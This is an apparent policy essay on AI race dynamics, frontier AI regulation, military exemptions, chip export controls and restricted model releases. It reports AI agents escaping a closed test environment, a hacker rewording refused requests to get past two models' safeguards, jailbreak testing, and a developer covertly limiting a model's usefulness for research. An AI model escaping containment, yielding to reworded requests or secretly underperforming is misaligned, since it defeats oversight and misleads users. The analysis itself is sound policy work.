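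The spending figure is now old, and it leaves out private companies, which make most of the investment. But Scharre is right that "arms race" is a poor name for competition that is largely commercial. He prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure.

This objection weakens the models less than it might seem to, because they depend on competitors believing that being first matters a great deal, not on military budgets growing at any particular rate. Scharre himself warns that armed forces could skip tests if they mistakenly believe they are in a race, and he advises governments to stop talking about one.

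His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Because of schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Like Chernobyl, the Osprey shows that organisations will sacrifice safety for speed even when they aren't racing a competitor, so ending competition between states would not eliminate the problem.

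Scharre also worries about a race to fight faster. If one side lets machines make faster decisions, the other may feel that it has to do the same, until neither can control a battle. Automated trading has caused similar trouble on stock markets, where prices have crashed within minutes. A regulator can pause all trading, but states have no such regulator and would have to agree to stop.

### Does safety cost performance?

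Both models assume that a competitor gives something up by being careful. Abiri (2025) disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and that governments gain very little by dropping safety rules to win. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead that came from taking risks would soon disappear.

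Abiri's point about short leads is useful. If being first brings only a few months' advantage, competitors lose little by coming second, and the models predict that they will be more cautious. But this holds only if competitors believe they have little to lose, and a few months may seem decisive to a company that expects its AI to help build the next model.

His claim that rules cost little is harder to apply to AI. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. A factory can keep running after it fits a filter, but a developer that stops training a model for a month loses a month of development time.

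Precautions differ in how much they set a competitor back. Some that would have prevented past accidents required little sacrifice. The chief designer of Chernobyl's reactor could probably have changed the control rods without losing much performance, and Anthropic could have cut its hacking tests off from the internet. Competition may still have distracted people from these problems, but it did not force them to choose between safety and performance. Waiting, however, gives rivals time to catch up.

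Customers might also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. This could work for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files. It is less likely to work for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, because customers rarely know how a developer runs its internal tests and are usually not the ones harmed.

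### Do the competitors share the disaster?

In both models, a disaster hurts the two rivals equally. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which it mainly hurts the state that caused it, as happened when the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets around the Second World War and flying accidents within the United States killed more than 15,000 people. The main results still held. A state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to prevent its rival's disaster, but the fear of losing is enough to make it take risks.

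Neither version covers a disaster that mostly harms people outside the race. Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada without harming the United States, and the Soviet Union eventually paid about a fifth of the costs. Hugging Face was not competing with OpenAI to build the most capable model. In such cases, the competitors have less reason to be careful than either version assumes.

Suppose each rival bears only a quarter of the harm assumed in the first model, and bystanders bear the rest. A disaster is then worth −0.25 to each rival. With e at 0.3, losing is worse than a disaster, so the assumption that both rivals would rather lose than cause one no longer holds. A state about to lose would deploy even if a disaster were almost certain. The models are therefore best suited to catastrophes that nobody could escape, such as a nuclear war. They probably understate the risk that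 competitors will take when accidents spill over onto others.

### Can companies hold back?

In September 2026, several AI companies said publicly that they were moving too fast. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted OpenAI on 9 September as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Three days later, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

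Amodei wrote his essay partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, reports his warning that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No developer could pay for an accident of that size, so most of the cost would fall on others.

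Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to compete less, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also allege that the coordination began to form months earlier, citing an open letter that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. The letter acknowledged that companies face strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

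The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case has some force, because companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on research while charging the same prices. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them.

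But in the race models, competitors avoid slowing down alone. In the first model, suppose two rivals are level, e is 0.3, and full deployment carries a 25% risk. If each expects the other to deploy partly, both do, and the overall risk is about 9%. If each expects the other to deploy fully, both do, and the risk is about 26%. Neither would gain by changing course alone, although both would be better off if both deployed partly. Public promises could help competitors reach that outcome if they believe each other, but if a court banned such promises, each company would have to guess what the other would do.

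Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, so competitors have a reason to distrust Amodei's warning even if it is right.

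Anthropic had argued against stopping alone, saying in a passage Downes quotes that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was needed. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back some of their work. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped from a closed test environment.

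On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

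The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

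These delays are better evidence of restraint than the essays, because the companies gave something up by waiting. They show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without an agreement, which is more than the simplest version of the race would predict. But OpenAI's second pause followed an escape by its agents, so it may show only that the company will stop after a scare. Anthropic said that no particular incident had prompted its delay, but Karpf thought it was winning, and a leader risks less by waiting. In the first model, the dangerous competitor is one that has fallen behind but still has a chance. A long delay by such a company would be much stronger evidence that firms can restrain themselves.

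## Civilian safety rules that exempt military AI

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. Laws on frontier AI leave developers less choice, but most of these laws exempt military use. A developer that must report a fault that kills a patient may therefore not have to report the same fault if it kills a bystander in a war.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as INNOQ's *Article 2* sets out. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly harm on the scale of the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents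 "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

A single death can be a serious incident. The Act does not set a deadline in days for model developers to report serious incidents, but a voluntary code of practice does. Developers who sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

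The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same product to armies and hospitals still has to follow the Act for the hospitals.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons for the exemption. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law is supposed to be a better framework for military matters. That second reason is weak where accidents are concerned. The laws of war require armies to take precautions to spare civilians, but they do not require anyone to tell a regulator about a software fault.

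The boundary of the exemption is also unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption fits badly with earlier European case law and that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. A program that searches travel records for terrorists could serve either.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt work that protects national security if that work respects international law and democratic institutions. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members.

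### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with at least 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold is ten times the European one.

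These companies must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says they must also publish a report on each new or modified frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a duty that the break-ins of 2026 make useful.

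Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but few accidents would qualify. The statute covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, and to arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon. This definition is narrower than ZwillGen's description of the category as model behaviour that causes or seriously risks death, injury or loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face may well have fallen outside the statutory definition.

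SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military operations, though the law has no general military exemption.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing with one of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they also brought the law into line with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes an important remaining difference, which is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to disclose an incident rather than the 15 days California allows.

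Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI rules from a budget bill, and Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* describes a second failed attempt later that year. New York has left room for compromise by letting its new AI office accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*.

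### The federal rules that came and went

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model", using "dual-use" in the wide sense. The category covered broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (numerical weights) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such threats were helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

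Until officials wrote a more technical definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government what training they planned, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

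Its closest replacement is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing.

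The public does not know where the threshold is. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who the trusted partners were, and that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed the framework. A test of hacking ability measures danger more directly than a computing threshold, which is crude but which anyone can read. If the test results are secret, however, a hospital cannot find out whether the model it uses was ever on the list.

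The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the government has not relied only on voluntary participation. CAISI, a separate federal centre, tests some models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the agreements behind this testing are also voluntary.

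| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for reporting an accident | Status in December 2026 | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | In force for these models | Exempt if exclusively military |
| **Council of Europe treaty** | AI that affects human rights, at any size | None | Open for ratification | National defence left out |
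| **California SB 53** | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | In force | Lawful federal activity left out of "catastrophic risk" |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Probably much as in California |
| **US order of 2023** | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | None for accidents | Revoked in January 2025 | Separate memorandum, since replaced |
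| **US order of 2026** | Models that pass a secret test of hacking ability | None | In force, but voluntary | Separate memorandum |

### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

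Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objected that officials could still waive some senior reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous.

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update to the 2023 weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published one by December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The memorandum also tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It requires them to test AI rigorously, make sure it is reliable and controllable, and review the weapons directive every year.

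A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision would reduce testing or commanders' room for judgement, and asked what the Pentagon would do to protect American and allied troops. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules, though the panel's approval did not make them law.

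The directive governs weapons, but a general-purpose model is not a weapon in many of its military uses. It might, for example, summarise intelligence reports for an officer who then picks a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tighter definitions within the current framework. The CSIS proposal would address the summarising model more directly, but it would also subject a lot of ordinary office software to weapons reviews.

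### The same flaw in a hospital and an army

Suppose a large Californian developer sells a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model sometimes merges records that look almost alike. In a hospital, it merges the files of two patients with similar names, and one dies of an allergic reaction to a drug. It also merges an army's reports on two lorries, and a strike kills a civilian driver whom the model confused with a fighter.

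| Where it happens | Who must hear about the hospital death | Who must hear about the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | The Commission's AI Office, from the developer, and the national medical-device authority, from the product's maker | Nobody under the AI Act, if the system is exclusively military |
| **California** | Probably nobody under SB 53 | Nobody under SB 53 |
| **New York, from January 2027** | Probably nobody under the RAISE Act | Probably nobody under the RAISE Act |
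| **US federal law** | The Food and Drug Administration, if the product is a medical device | Nobody outside the military under the June 2026 orders |

If the developer had signed the code, it would have ten days to report the patient's death in Europe after learning that its model was involved. If the hospital's product counts as a medical device, European medical-device law also gives its maker up to ten days to report. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will not apply to medical devices until at least August 2027.

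In the United States, the relevant reporting rules are mostly in medical law. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and a manufacturer generally has 30 days. However, a product that only summarises records may not count as a medical device. A single death from a mixed-up file is also not the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 addresses.

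So the military exemption makes a clear difference in Europe but very little in California, where the frontier AI law probably wouldn't cover either death. To learn about such flaws, the state would first have to lower its threshold for reporting civilian accidents.

The two customers may also never hear about each other's accident. If the strike came first, the army could find the flaw, tell its crews to check for merged records, and classify the report. None of these AI laws would require the army to warn the hospital. If the patient died first, the developer would have to tell the European authorities, which have no duty to pass the report on to an army.

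### Does the exemption leave a gap?

Critics of the exemption must first show that armies and civilians use the same models. In the United States this is official policy, since the June memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the national security workforce. There is less overlap in the specialised models that steer some drones.

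A fault that shows up with one customer must also matter to the other. This is likely if the fault is in the shared weights, as in the example. It is less likely if the fault comes from the army's fine-tuning, sensors or crew training, as the record of the Patriot and Aegis systems suggests. Telling which kind of fault it is usually takes an investigation, and that is harder for an investigator who sees only one customer's accidents.

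The information must also not get through by another route. Armies talk to their suppliers, and contracts can require fault reports. The memorandum encourages threat-intelligence sharing, joint testing and joint security research with AI companies. But these partnerships are meant to protect models from thieves and attackers, and companies join them voluntarily, so a fault that kills a foreign lorry driver might not come up.

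Finally, the harm must be able to reach people outside the armed forces. Otherwise, the army could reasonably treat the fault as an internal matter. The Iranian airliner shows that such harm can reach civilians. Together, these points make a good case that a gap exists for shared models, and a much weaker one for purpose-built military systems.

Defenders of the exemption have a strong argument against publishing fault reports, since an enemy who learned that a targeting model confuses similar vehicles would paint its own to match. Officials could still send the reports privately to developers. The June 2026 order already has officials run classified tests and share the results with developers as appropriate. They could report faults the same way, with the military details removed, because a developer needs to know that its model merges similar records but not which lorry the army was following.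 Collecting these reports would create a new target for spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises about the data that federal agencies will hold on frontier models.

Another reply is that the military does its own testing, often in harsher conditions than a civilian regulator would think of, such as an enemy jamming a model's data. But tests before deployment don't replace reports afterwards, and outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the tests. In June, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Gallego had to ask the Pentagon which specific measures it was taking to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies.

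The best reply is that some duties apply to the model before anyone sells it. The European exemption covers AI "systems", meaning finished applications, while the systemic-risk duties fall on developers of general-purpose "models". A developer that sells in Europe has to test its model whether or not an army later buys a copy. In the example, a good test might have caught the merging of records before either death.

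That reply covers the period before the sale but not what happens afterwards. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, so an accident in an exempt military system arguably does not count, even when the fault is in the model. Developers may also know little about how a customer has changed their model. According to Hochul's memorandum on the original New York law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. If an army made the changes, the report could consist mostly of that description.

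Much of the gap would close if armies had to tell the developer when they traced a dangerous fault to a commercial model, and the developer had to fix it or warn its other customers. Armies could still keep their operations secret.

### Does military demand weaken civilian safety?

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the push to sell AI to the armed forces is lowering the level of safety that everyone, including civilians, accepts.

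Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the everyday risks people normally accept. He said that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both, and that they use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits. Because military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, the looser limits could spread to hospitals and power grids.

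Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, the first of which is faster adoption. A developer that wants defence work therefore has a reason to move quickly, and it may not want to maintain a careful civilian model alongside a hurried military one. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) treats the memorandum as a loosening of limits and says its support for civil liberties is only nominal.

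Military influence can also improve civilian AI, as Khlaaf and West acknowledge. A military buyer that insists on reliable software may improve the version everyone gets, and the memorandum does call for reliability. Their account of the Cold War is also rather generous. Nuclear engineers may have debated acceptable risk with elected officials, but the planners of Starfish Prime did not consult the owners of other countries' satellites. Their argument would be much stronger with a clear case of a developer that relaxed a safety limit for its civilian customers after winning a military contract.

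### Who sets the limits on use?

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

Two courts then reached different results. In August a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional because the government had made it in retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported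 in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied laws with different tests. A government can have a genuine security concern about a supplier and also punish it for its public statements. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, which is the question that matters most for accidents.

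The government has some reason to worry that a company could switch off an army's software in the middle of a battle. The June memorandum therefore requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw then needs approval to repair the army's copy. People can die when a repair is slow, as they did at Dhahran. A contract could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the army to accept or reject a safety fix.

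Anthropic's limits were not a good substitute for law. They would have applied only to Anthropic's models, and the military could have bought from a competitor with looser limits. Legislators are better placed to set limits for every supplier, and they can demand evidence from the Pentagon that a company would never see.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training that is too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning it would let the biggest companies shape the rules in their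 own favour. That is a fair worry about any law that a leading company drafts, though compulsory outside testing would at least take some decisions out of the company's hands.

These duties would apply during development, before anyone knows who will buy the model, so they would protect bystanders to military operations as well as hospital patients. They alone would not make an army report a fault it found later. The government that would gain the power to block training has also just ordered its armed forces to get the newest models as fast as possible. An agency with no military customers and a duty to report to Congress would find it easier to block training.

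## Limits on who can obtain dual-use AI

Rules on testing and reporting apply to whoever builds a model. Governments and companies can also limit who gets the technology by controlling access to three things: the chips that train and run a model, its weights, and the hosted service through which customers use it on the developer's computers.

| Point of control | What a limit can stop | What it cannot stop |
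|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Very large training runs, and running a frontier model for many users | Small-scale use of copied weights, or work on chips the buyer already has |
| **Weights** | Outsiders removing safeguards or adapting the model | Rivals building a similar model, or any use after a leak |
| **Hosted use** | Particular customers and particular requests | Harmful requests that look legitimate, or a switch to another model |

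### From Wassenaar to the American chip rules

An export control list describes goods by their technical properties, and officials can refuse a licence for a listed item or grant one with conditions. The best-known list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which grew out of a Cold War export-control body. CFG counted 42 participating countries in 2024. They agree on the list, but each country issues licences under its own law.

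The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to AI. In 2024 it covered some chipmaking equipment but did not explicitly list the computing hardware behind advanced AI. It also exempts software that is "generally available to the public". That exemption makes sense for ordinary software such as a spreadsheet program, but it could mean that an AI developer needs a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer and no licence to post them online for everyone.

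The United States went further on its own in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and supercomputer parts. The bureau expanded the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Japan and the Netherlands joined by limiting exports of chip-making equipment, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths.

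American policy has since moved both toward and away from such limits. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

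In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. A chip must score below 21,000 for "total processing performance", which depends on its speed and the precision of its calculations. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' specifications, and buyers must screen remote users. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

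Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold them remote access. Lawyers may dispute the legality of such deals for some time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in May that exporters had long needed a licence for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster considers the government's more recent claims about past deals open to challenge.

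Since 19 November 2026, a rule covering rental has required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of processing performance, or about 570 chips at the top of the range in January's rule. The American universities that had 100 to 300 chips for research would fall well below it. The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

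The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Stopping them completely will probably be hard, because the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer can rent through an intermediary. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Chip controls are better at making a large project slower and more expensive than at preventing it.

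### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy, and it cannot make users install a safer version. Export law now does little to prevent publication, because the November rule also removed the control on weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies too much by task for a more exact figure. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. In that evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting software flaws.

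The main argument for keeping weights closed is that safeguards on open models are easy to remove. The developer of a closed model can also block an abusive customer or fix a fault for all users. Even a temporary restriction may help. If open models trail by eight months, withholding a dangerous model's weights in April gives defenders until about December to fix the weaknesses the model could be used to exploit.

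Uren replies that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". His best evidence is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. The hacker said he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted. Uren says that someone could now do the same with an open model on their own computer, and that governments should focus on improving security.

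The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail, but it is weaker evidence that limits are pointless. A developer that notices such a hacker can at least close his account. The hacking was also routine, whereas closed models' advantage was in finding and exploiting flaws.

Security researchers use open models to find bugs, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate an attack on its systems when commercial models refused its requests. Publishing the weights of most models therefore seems reasonable. When a model is far ahead of others at something dangerous, it is better to wait until defenders have had time to prepare, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

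### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took this approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

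Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to selected defenders. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access", meaning that defenders get a capability before attackers do.

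Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, whose danger some people thought was exaggerated. It distinguished finding flaws from writing exploits that use them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

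The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

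This supports the decision to restrict the model. If earlier models could already find many flaws, the new danger was that attackers could turn those flaws into working attacks faster than defenders could fix them. Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued instead that keeping a model for internal use is risky and that developers learn more from a general release. He suggested releasing a version that refuses more requests than necessary or sends risky ones to a weaker model.

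### Fable 5 and the June shutdown

Anthropic released something similar two months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for Glasswing members. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

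According to Quartz (2026), testers spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for a "universal jailbreak", a way around all the safeguards at once, and found none. But Anthropic said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

Customers knew when these safeguards replaced Fable 5's answer, but Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had also covertly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research, and that it changed course after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Secret limits are bad for safety because a researcher who does not know about them may rely on a worse answer.

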